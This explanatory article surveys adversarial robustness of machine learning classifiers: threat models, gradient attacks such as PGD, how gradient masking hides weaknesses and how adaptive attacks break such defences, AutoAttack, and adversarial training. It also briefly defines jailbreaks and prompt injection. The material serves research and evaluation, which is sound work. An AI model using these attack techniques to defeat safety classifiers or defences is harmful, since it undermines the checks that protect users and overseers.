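# Why the adversarial robustness of machine learning systems is hard to guarantee

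## What it means to guarantee a model's behaviour on manipulated inputs

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than hand-written rules. A classifier, the kind of model that researchers in this field have studied most, takes an input such as an image or an email and returns one label from a fixed list. Developers usually judge it by its accuracy, the share of test inputs not seen in training that it labels correctly. A classifier is adversarially robust if it also gives the right label when someone chooses or alters the input to make it fail. Researchers call an altered input that produces a wrong label an adversarial example, and it can look ordinary. In the standard illustration, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) repeats, a network labels a photograph "panda" and then gives another label to a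 copy that people cannot tell from the original.

The problem is older than modern image recognition. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described spammers who got past filters by adding innocent words to their emails, and modelled filtering as a game between classifier and adversary. Soon afterwards, *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek) dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the filter perfectly. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which first appeared in 2013, showed that attackers could get PDF malware past detectors by following the gradient, the direction in which the model's output changes fastest. Attacks on image classifiers followed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow,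 Shlens and Szegedy, 2014).

### Noise, drift and manipulation

An input can be unreliable for different reasons. Random noise includes the grain that a camera sensor adds in poor light. Natural drift occurs when, for example, a hospital buys a new scanner and its images no longer look like those in the training data. In manipulation, someone deliberately changes the input.

Noise and drift can do a lot of damage, but neither depends on where the classifier is weak. Dalvi and colleagues used this point to argue that methods for handling drift would not also handle spammers. Those methods allow the data to change over time, but they do not allow the change to depend on the classifier, as it does when spammers adapt to a filter.

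A guarantee against manipulation has to cover every input that an attacker could send. If random noise makes a classifier fail on one image in a million, the average failure rate describes the danger well. An average also works for drift, but it has to be taken over future data, which makes it harder to estimate. An attacker who finds one of the failing images, however, can send it every time, so the rarity of these images helps only by making them harder to find.

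Szegedy and colleagues compared the effects of random noise and deliberately computed changes on a small network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of scanned handwritten digits. The network misread 2% of the original test images. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.06, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, raised the error to 2.2%. Changes of about the same size (0.062 on average), computed for that particular network, raised it to 100%. On another set of digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the images hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

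### Threat models and budgets

A guarantee needs a limit on the inputs that the attacker may send. If the attacker may replace a photograph of a panda with one of a bus, then "bus" is the right answer. The limit comes from a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change.

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) sets out the possible goals, knowledge and capabilities of an attacker. The attacker may want any wrong label or one specific wrong label. The attacker's knowledge ranges from everything, including the training data and the model's learned parameters (a "white-box" attack), to only what they can learn by sending queries (a "black-box" attack). Biggio and Roli doubt that anyone ever starts with no knowledge, since a person attacking an animal classifier already knows that its developers trained it on pictures of animals. Some attackers can tamper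 with the training data, while others can change only the inputs to the finished model, which is the case that matters here. Attackers also face practical constraints, such as a malware author's need to keep the malware working.

A proof that covers every permitted input holds whatever the attacker knows, even if they have a full copy of the model. The guarantee therefore only needs to specify which inputs are permitted. For images, researchers usually do this with a distance measure and a maximum distance from the original image.

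A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel. The ℓ∞ distance between two such images is the largest difference in any single number. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest distance that the threat model allows. A common choice is ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞, which lets the attacker change all 3,072 numbers at once, each by up to eight of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image file. Changing every number by the full eight steps moves the image an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74. But an ℓ2 budget of 1.74 would also let the attacker turn a single pixel from black to white, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids, so the choice of distance matters as much as the size of ε.

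Goodfellow and colleagues justify small budgets by the precision of the data. If a change is too small for the sensor or file format to record, a classifier has no good reason to react to it. For larger budgets, the distance is a stand-in for "looks the same to a person". Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) present it that way in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* and ask for better measures of similarity. This stand-in is more convenient than realistic. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), who had full access to deployed systems with millions of users, argue that most real attackers either cannot make tiny pixel-level changes or have no reason to limit themselves to them. A guarantee can therefore be sound within its budget and still not cover the attacks a system faces.

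The permitted inputs are even harder to list for text. A language model is trained to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one, and developers build chat assistants on top of such models. The prompt is the text the model receives, which can include the developer's instructions, the user's question and any accompanying documents. A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets the model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone places text in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model obeys that text against its user's wishes. Both are manipulated inputs, but the attacker writes them freely instead of slightly changing an existing input. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that such attacks typically do not fit the framework of small, bounded changes.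 The discussion here starts with images because the definitions are clearest for them.

### Ordinary risk and robust risk

Mądry and colleagues turn the threat model into a formula. Let f be the model and L its loss, a number that is large when the answer is wrong and small when it is right. Training normally aims for a low ordinary risk, the expected loss over inputs x and correct labels y from the data:

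ordinary risk = E[ L(f(x), y) ]

Robust risk puts an attacker between the data and the model:

robust risk = E[ max L(f(x + δ), y) ], where the maximum runs over every change δ of size at most ε

The maximum is inside the expectation, so the attacker sees each input before choosing the most damaging change to it. Replacing the maximum with an average over random δ gives a measure of robustness to noise instead.

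When the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, robust risk is the share of inputs on which at least one permitted change (including no change at all) leaves the model with a wrong answer. The remaining share is robust accuracy, which Evtimov and colleagues describe as the usual measure in the research literature. Robust risk is still an average over ordinary data, since x is drawn from that data. A robust accuracy of 60% means that the model answers correctly on 60% of ordinary images whatever change is made within the budget, and that for each of the other 40% at least one such change produces a wrong answer.

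### A linear example

The gap between the average and the maximum can be very large, even for a classifier simple enough to work through by hand. The argument comes from Goodfellow and colleagues. Suppose a classifier has 3,072 inputs, each with a weight of +1 or −1, and adds up the weighted inputs to get a score. A positive score means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". Then suppose every input moves up or down by ε = 8/255, or about 0.031 (ignoring inputs already at 0 or 1, which have no room to move further).

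If a coin toss decides each direction, each input is equally likely to add ε to the score or subtract it. Most of these contributions cancel. Their sum has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of ε × √3072, or about 1.7.

An attacker who knows the weights can lower the score by subtracting ε from every input whose weight is +1 and adding ε to every input whose weight is −1. None of these changes cancel, so the score falls by ε × 3,072, or about 96. This is √3,072, or roughly 55, times the previous shift.

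Suppose the classifier gives a picture of a cat a score of 20. Random signs would have to shift the score by more than 11 standard deviations to change the label, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent terms, puts the probability of that below 1 in 10^28. An attacker can change the label with only a quarter of the budget, because moving every input two steps out of 255 in the right direction shifts the score by 24. Even a very large number of random noise tests on this picture would almost certainly miss this weakness, though an attacker could exploit it on the first attempt.

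In general, with n inputs and weights of average size m, the attacker can shift the score by εmn. The shift grows with the number of inputs even though no single input changes by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. With an ε of 0.25, which left the digits legible to people, the model's error rate rose from 1.6% on clean images to 99% on attacked ones. They also found that training a neural network on images with random noise of the same maximum size gave it little protection, since it still misclassified between 86% and 90% of adversarial examples.

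*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) examined a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs and found it at least 15 times more robust to random noise than to chosen changes. Deep networks are not linear, but Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that the √d ratio (d being the number of inputs) also holds up to constant factors for nonlinear classifiers, provided that the boundary between two labels is nearly flat close to the image. They also considered an attacker who can only search within a random subset of directions. With 1% of the dimensions, such an attacker needs a change only about ten times larger than the best possible one. They tested restricted attackers on four image networks, and the average sizes of the changes needed were within about 10% of the predicted values.

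However, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured how networks behave between an image and its adversarial version, and found more nonlinearity in the attacked direction than in random ones. This contradicts the linear explanation's assumption that the network is roughly linear around each input. The example is best read as proof that high dimension and a simple model are enough to cause the problem, and as weaker evidence about its cause in deep networks. The result of Fawzi and colleagues may well still hold, since it requires a flat boundary between labels, not a linear output everywhere.

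### What random tests can prove

Ordinary testing can bound how often a model fails on randomly drawn inputs. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 random noisy images and the model labels all of them correctly. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of this result would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below roughly 0.1% on the distribution the images were drawn from. That may be a sufficient guarantee for random noise.

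Random noise tests give no information about an input that an attacker picks. The linear classifier above would pass 3,000 or even three billion of them on its cat picture and remain just as easy to fool, because more tests tighten the bound on the average without changing the maximum. Testing every permitted image is also infeasible. Each of the picture's 3,072 numbers can take 17 possible values (eight steps down, eight steps up, or no change), which gives about 10^3,780 images around a single picture.

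Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability pockets that random sampling around an image rarely hits. They speculated that these pockets might lie near virtually every test image, as rational numbers lie near every real number. They said they did not know how common the pockets are.

### Bounds from above and below

Evidence about the worst case has to come from elsewhere. One source is an attack, a deliberate search for a failing input within the budget. A successful attack proves that the model is not robust for that image, but an unsuccessful one doesn't prove that it is, since a better search might have succeeded. Mądry and colleagues concede that one can never be certain that an attack has found the worst example.

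The other source is a certificate, which is a proof that the model gives the same output for every input within a stated distance of a given input. A certificate rules out every attack within that distance, including attacks nobody has invented yet, but failing to find a proof does not show that an adversarial example exists.

For a single image, attacks and certificates give upper and lower bounds on the same number. *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019), a survey, calls this number pointwise robustness, the smallest budget at which the classifier stops being robust on that input. An attack that succeeds at a distance of 0.05 shows that the number is at most 0.05, and a certificate for a distance of 0.02 shows that it is at least 0.02.

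Attacks and certificates can also bound robust accuracy on a whole test set. If a model correctly labels 900 of 1,000 images, and attacks within the budget make it mislabel 400 of those, its robust accuracy is at most 50%. This upper bound is called empirical robustness. If certificates at the same budget cover 300 of the correctly labelled images, robust accuracy is at least 30%, a lower bound called certified accuracy. It is unknown whether an attack within the budget would succeed on the other 200 correctly labelled images. Certified accuracy counts only correctly labelled images because a classifier that answers "cat" to everything has a certificate for every image but is useless.

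Published robustness figures are easy to misread. Mądry and colleagues report that their network reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, against the strongest attacks they tried. That figure is an upper limit on the network's robust accuracy. Biggio and Roli write that white-box attacks give empirical upper bounds on how far performance can degrade. The qualifier "empirical" matters because the true worst case can be worse than any a tester has found.

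For the linear classifier, the two bounds are equal. The largest possible shift is exactly ε times the sum of the weights' sizes, about 96, so any correctly labelled image whose score is more than 96 from zero has a certificate, and any image closer than that has an adversarial example. This simple calculation doesn't work for deep networks. Szegedy and colleagues computed a limit on how much each layer of the image network AlexNet can magnify a change in its input. Small limits would have ruled out adversarial examples. The product of the eight limits is nearly 800,000, which is a valid bound on the whole network's magnification but far too loose to certify robustness to changes of any practical size. A wide gap between the two bounds may come from a weak attack, a loose proof or both, and the two percentages alone are not enough to tell which.

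## How attacks search for failures, and why a failed search proves little

An attack on an image classifier searches for the maximum loss in the definition of robust risk, and a failed search may only mean that the attack was poor. Two re-evaluations, in 2018 and 2020, found that poor attacks explained most of the robustness claims they examined.

### Following the gradient

An attacker with a copy of the model can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, this is a list of 3,072 slopes, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as one number in the image rises. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, uses only the signs of these slopes. It moves every number by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

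x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(f(x), y))

This is the best possible attack against the linear cat-and-dog classifier, because the slopes are the same everywhere. In a deep network the slopes change as the image changes, so a direction that raises the loss near the original image may lower it further out. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that the method demonstrated how linear networks are but was never a strong test, and that many defences stop it almost completely.

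Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that Mądry and colleagues popularised, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the slopes after each one:

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj( xᵢ + α · sign(∇L(f(xᵢ), y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Proj moves the image back inside the budget if the step has taken it outside. For an ℓ∞ budget, Proj clips any number that has moved more than ε from its original value to the nearest permitted one. The attacker repeats the step a set number of times, then starts again from other random points within the budget, because a search can end where every small step lowers the loss even though a more damaging image exists elsewhere. Carlini and colleagues write that such attacks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, but they also cite work that needed a million steps.

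### Gradient masking

PGD fails if the slopes carry no useful information. Suppose the linear classifier outputs only the word "cat" or "dog", without a score. The output then has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so PGD never moves, and a careless tester would record perfect robustness. Yet moving every input value two steps out of 255 in the right direction still changes the label from "cat" to "dog".

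In gradient masking, a defence hides the gradients that attacks follow, but the inputs that cause failures remain. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, described three forms of it and found a way around each.

Gradients are "shattered" when some step in the defence has no usable slope. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that on a ten-level scale 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, which makes the slope zero. The encoding's designers reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the model's answer but a smooth approximation to compute the slopes. The approximate slopes were slightly wrong at each step, but following them over many steps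 reduced accuracy to 0%.

Randomised defences cause a different problem. If a defence alters each input at random before classifying it, the slopes an attacker computes for one random draw differ from those for the next. One defence resized and padded every image at random. Under the strongest attack its designers tried, the model still correctly classified 32.8% of the images it had originally got right, and they ruled out an attack over more of the random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the slopes over many draws at each step of their attack. Accuracy fell to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

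Gradients can vanish or explode in long chains of computation because the gradient through a chain is a product of many factors, so it can shrink towards zero or grow without limit. The PixelDefend defence uses a generative model (a model trained to produce realistic images) to clean each input, pixel by pixel, before classification. Its designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and thought that attacking the whole chain was impractical. Athalye and colleagues replaced the chain's gradients with an approximation and cut accuracy to 9%.

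Masking can also arise by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot*, a 2025 study of classifiers for voting ballots, found that trained models often gave one answer with a confidence of exactly 1. Limited numerical precision then made the gradient zero, and the attack stalled until the researchers changed the loss function.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were said to withstand an attacker with full access, and none came with a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. By the researchers' count, the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. One of the six was a method for detecting adversarial examples that its designers had not proposed as a defence. The two defences that didn't rely on masked gradients used adversarial training, which means training the model on adversarial examples, and the claims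 made for them held up.

### The attacker moves second

Most of these designers had tested their defences, but with attacks better suited to other models. Athalye and colleagues therefore ask for an adaptive attack, one designed after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of how it works. If the designer patches the defence in response to an attack, the old results no longer count, and someone has to design a new attack for the new version.

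The assumption that the attacker knows the design comes from cryptography, where it is called Kerckhoffs' principle. Carlini and colleagues allow a defence to keep a secret only if, like an encryption key, the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it by sending queries. Fresh random numbers for each input qualify, but a fixed secret vector added to the model's output doesn't, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. Athalye and colleagues also reject artificial limits on computing time, because a model is no more robust if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one.

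If a designer claims 50% robust accuracy, a single attack within the stated threat model that pushes accuracy below 50% refutes the claim. No number of failed attacks can prove it, so a tester can report at most that a serious attempt failed.

### Warning signs of a weak evaluation

Some failed attempts are visibly poor. A perfect attack would follow certain rules, such as never doing worse when it has a larger budget. If the measured results break one of these rules, the fault must lie in the attack, and the robustness figure is too high. Carlini and colleagues list a number of such signs, several of which come from the 2018 re-evaluation:

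- The attack succeeds on fewer than 100% of images even with an unlimited budget. With no limit, the attacker could simply replace the image with one from another class. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 is already enough to turn any image into plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing there.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.
- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
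- An attack that uses no gradients, or that borrows adversarial examples from another model, does better than an attack with full access.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack missed.
- Doubling the number of steps still raises the success rate, which means that the search had not finished.
- The testers used only the attack that the model was trained on.

Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could pass every check on the list, and that some of the strongest defences known in 2019 did not meet every recommendation.

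### Thirteen more defences and a standard test

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimate that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They picked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them. In most cases, accuracy under attack fell to that of an undefended baseline model.

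The thirteen defences were not a random sample, since Tramèr and colleagues chose them to illustrate different ideas, so the count is not a failure rate for the whole field. But they chose the defences before they knew the results, and they reported every case. Their attacks needed no new techniques. Designers had often reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence without changing it to fit their own. They had also often chosen the loss badly, so that even finding its maximum would not have produced a wrong label.

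Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. A month later, Croce and Hein (2020) published an automated test in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, but they offered it as a minimum check, which is compatible with that conclusion. Researchers had been choosing and tuning the attacks on their own defences, often badly, so readers couldn't tell good defences from bad ones without an independent test. Even researchers who tried to follow the 2019 guidelines had evaluated their defences incorrectly.

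The AutoAttack test runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, starting with large steps and halving them when progress stalls. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and needs only the model's scores, so masked gradients do not affect it.

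The two versions of PGD differ in their loss. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. When that probability is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the gradient becomes zero. Multiplying all the model's scores by a large constant has this effect without changing any of the labels it predicts. Croce and Hein's alternative divides the gap between the correct label's score and the highest score among the other labels by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying every score by the same constant doesn't change this ratio. One CIFAR-10 model's accuracy was 80% under the cross-entropy version and 41% under the other.

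A defence called k-Winners-Take-All shows why defences need to be tested with several kinds of attack. It keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the input make the output jump. Tramèr and colleagues describe it as deliberately designed to mask gradients. Its designers reported 52% accuracy under attack. In Croce and Hein's tests, the cross-entropy attack reduced accuracy to 40%, FAB found no adversarial examples, and Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, reduced accuracy to 20%. A gradient-free attack that beats one with full access to the network is among the warning signs above.

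Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original paper reported for 48 of 49 models without random components, and for the other model the two figures differed by 0.03 percentage points. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network fell only about three points, to 44%.

Public leaderboards then adopted the test. RobustBench had evaluated more than 120 models by 2022, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), and lists each model's best-known accuracy figure beside its AutoAttack result. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that such leaderboards excluded defences that use randomness or steps without gradients, because these are hard to evaluate. A standard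 test is therefore least reliable on the defences most likely to mask their gradients.

### Evaluations since 2024

These problems persist. Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a defence published in 2024, classifies several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines the predictions of several layers. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) reproduced an accuracy of about 62% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Running PGD for 500 steps lowered accuracy to 54%. They then searched for adversarial images using a version of the defence that simply averaged the layers' predictions, and the real defence's accuracy on those images was 33%. Averaging over the randomness and further tuning the attack reduced accuracy to 11% on a sample of 100 images.

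Zhang and colleagues also tested the original attack by retraining the model's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The attack found one for only 60% of the images. But the first version of their own report also contained a mistake. The defence's designer discovered a bug that let changes exceed the budget. Zhang and colleagues now save the altered images and check them with a separate program.

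Much recent work concerns diffusion purification, in which a model trained to remove noise cleans each image before classification. Its randomness and its long chain of computation can each mask gradients. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) reports that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of these defences, and *NADD* (2026) warns that a common shortcut for computing their gradients can also overestimate it. Both papers therefore use stronger attacks, which take so much computation that each paper tests only 512 images per dataset. That sample size alone leaves a sampling error of up to about four percentage points either way.

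Some designers still count gradient masking as a benefit. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes part of its defense's robustness to code that blocks gradients from reaching the attacker. An attacker with a copy of the model could rewrite that code, so by the standards of 2018 the blocking is not evidence of robustness.

Some newer evaluations are more careful. *Keep It Real* (2025) attacked defences that compress and reconstruct each image. One defence masked its gradients, and adaptive attacks broke it, while those with the most realistic reconstructions lost little accuracy. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which tests purifiers on images of web pages, checked on 20 pages whether its attack had converged. Running the attack longer cut one purifier's accuracy by another 15 points, though the small sample leaves an uncertainty range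 of 2.5 to 30 points.

Designers now also commonly run the masking checks on their own defences, but passing them is weak evidence. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 77% accuracy under AutoAttack for a randomised defence, and correctly notes that Square Attack does worse than the gradient-based attacks. It also treats it as reassuring that accuracy keeps falling as PGD takes more steps, but by the 2019 checklist, a curve that has not levelled off means the attack needs more steps. The paper's PGD attack averaged over five random draws, whereas Zhang and colleagues saw gains up to about 100 draws on the defence they broke. The 77% may therefore be well above the true figure.

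Few defences get an independent test. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective, and try to automate this analysis with language models. As of March 2025, their best system broke 21% of 51 real implementations, but language models have since become much better at programming. Of 211 defence papers with public code, the researchers could get only 46 to work, mostly because the software was out of date or poorly documented.

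## Training a model on its own worst cases

The two defences that survived the 2018 re-evaluation both used adversarial training, which remains the most widely studied defence for image classifiers. It trains a model to minimise robust risk, the average worst-case loss defined earlier.

### One training step

Mądry and colleagues write this goal as a minimum over a maximum:

choose θ to minimise E[ max L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

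Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The attacker picks δ within the budget to raise the loss, and the developer picks θ to lower it.

In each training step for their CIFAR-10 network, Mądry and colleagues first held the parameters fixed and attacked a batch of training images with PGD. The attack started at a random point within the budget of 8/255 and took seven steps of 2/255 each. They then computed how the loss on the altered images, with their original labels, depended on each parameter, and moved every parameter slightly in the direction that lowered the loss. The updated network had different weak points, so they ran a new attack on the next batch.

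The second stage relies on Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation. It implies that, under certain smoothness conditions, the slope of the worst-case loss equals the slope of the loss on the worst image. If the attack has found that image, a small enough update on it alone will therefore lower the worst-case loss. In practice, deep networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds the worst image only approximately, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the loss on attacked training images fall steadily.

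### Why the result carries no proof

A small enough worst-case loss on an image would prove that no permitted change can fool the network there. But PGD returns only the highest loss it has found, which may be lower than the true maximum. Adversarial training therefore pushes down a lower bound, and a low lower bound is compatible with a high maximum. (Certified training, a later subject, pushes down an upper bound instead.)

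Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that the gap was small. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but accepted that isolated, more damaging images could still exist.

A model trained against a weak attack can remain vulnerable to a stronger one. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network on examples from the one-step fast gradient sign method with a large perturbation budget, it overfitted to the narrow set of images that this attack produces and had no robustness to projected gradient descent (PGD), a multi-step attack.

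The linear cat-and-dog classifier is an exception because its worst-case shift has an exact formula. The first stage therefore needs no search, and a low training loss bounds the maximum.

### Progress on CIFAR-10

The public leaderboard RobustBench tracks the method's progress at a budget of 8/255 in ℓ∞. The table gives the leaderboard's best-known robust accuracy for a selection of networks, so every figure in the last column is an upper bound on the network's true robust accuracy. The two numbers in a network's name are its depth and width.

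| Year | Network | Additional training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n/a | WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | none | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10, Mądry and colleagues | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | unlabelled real images | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | real images | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
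| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |

More data accounts for much of the gain. A version of the 2020 WideResNet-70-16 trained without outside images reaches only 57% robust accuracy and 85% clean accuracy. Later developers replaced the outside images with images from generative models.

Larger networks help too. Three entries from 2021 each used 100 million generated images, and their robust accuracy rises with size, from 58.5% for a small ResNet-18 to 63.4% for a WideResNet-28-10 and 66.1% for a WideResNet-70-16. Mądry and colleagues had expected this, because a robust classifier has to separate whole boxes of permitted images instead of single points, which takes a more complicated boundary. Their smallest networks, when trained against PGD, assigned every image to the same class.

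Progress on the leaderboard has since stalled. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the 2024 network in first place.

The runner-up scores higher under AutoAttack, at 75.28%, but an attack adapted to its design lowers that to 73.10%. Robust accuracy is lower on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the best entry on RobustBench has 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy.

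### How far scale can go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked whether more computing power would close the remaining gap. They trained eight sizes of network, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They then fitted a formula to the results:

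loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. B and E depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones. The formula predicted the losses well on two sets of generated images that Bartoldson and colleagues left out of the fit.

The fit suggested that earlier developers had used networks that were too large and datasets that were too small. A network less than a third the size of the previous record holder, with the same computing budget, reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with the record holder's 70.69%. A network built with a larger budget reached 73.71% and leads the table.

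The same formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations even with unlimited perfect data, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. Their best network took a little over 10^21 operations, so the estimate extrapolates by a factor of nearly a billion and the exact figure is unreliable. But even if it is a thousand times too high, human performance on these tiny photographs would still be far out of reach.

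To find out why accuracy might level off below 100%, the researchers examined the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Three of them and the language model GPT-4 labelled each image. The team counted an image as valid if two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed the original object. For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people agreed on the same wrong class.

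If people classified all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy under this attack would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. The agreement is suggestive, but there were only three raters, all from the research team, and the attack targeted the network rather than people. The study does show that a budget of 8/255 is sometimes large enough to change what an image depicts, so that the original label is no longer correct. Excluding these invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy only to 79.49%, so it still fails on about a fifth of the valid ones.

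Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 vision models and found that a tenfold increase in training data cut the attack success rate by 3.2% on average, while a tenfold increase in model size cut it by 13.4%. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) examined language models that classify text, including spam. To bring the success rate of GCG, an attack that uses gradients to choose tokens, below 10%, larger models needed less adversarial training relative to the computation used in their original training. On spam, the required computation grew with an exponent of 0.60, so a tenfold increase in scale required only about four times as much. These results are more encouraging than those for images, but the models faced the same kind of attack in testing as in training.

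### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training can make a network less robust on unseen images if it continues for too long. Ordinary training rarely has this problem, so developers usually train for as long as they can. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment and measured the error on test images under a ten-step PGD attack. The error fell to 43.2% shortly after they first reduced the size of the parameter updates, then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the error rose from 62.7% to 85.5% at a budget of 4/255.

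Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting. Stopping training early avoids most of the damage. TRADES, a method that came after plain PGD training, had reported an error of 43.4%, which researchers took for a substantial improvement. With early stopping, plain PGD training did just as well, with an error of 43.2%, though that figure is slightly optimistic because Rice and colleagues chose the stopping point using the test images. Of the other remedies they tried, only extra unlabelled data clearly beat early stopping, and only sometimes. That fits the leaderboard's gains from generated images, which let developers train for longer without repeating the same pictures.

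Some researchers have looked for signs of good generalisation in the shape of the loss. A minimum is flat if small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) linked flatness to better robustness on unseen images, and *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2026) worked out how far this link holds. A layer of a network multiplies its inputs by its weights, so a small change to the inputs can have the same effect as a small change to the weights. Flatness in the network's second-to-last layer therefore limits how fast the loss can change as the image changes.

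This limit holds only in a neighbourhood of the image. Walter and colleagues show that flat minima imply local but not global robustness, and that robustness further out requires the loss to curve sharply away from the data. In their experiments, adversarial examples often lay in large, flat regions where the network was confidently wrong. A flat minimum therefore does not guarantee that the network is robust across an entire given budget.

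### Changes the training did not include

Adversarial training lowers the loss only on the kinds of change its attack produces. Suppose the linear classifier gives a cat a score of 100. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can lower the score by about 96, which leaves the label unchanged. Training at 8/255 does not prevent an attacker with a budget of 9/255 from lowering the score by 108 and changing the label.

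Mądry and colleagues saw the same pattern in their MNIST network, which kept 89% accuracy against their strongest attack at the training budget of 0.3 but became much less accurate just above that budget. Even within its training budget, their CIFAR-10 network was more accurate against the seven-step attack used in training (50.0%) than against a 20-step version (45.8%).

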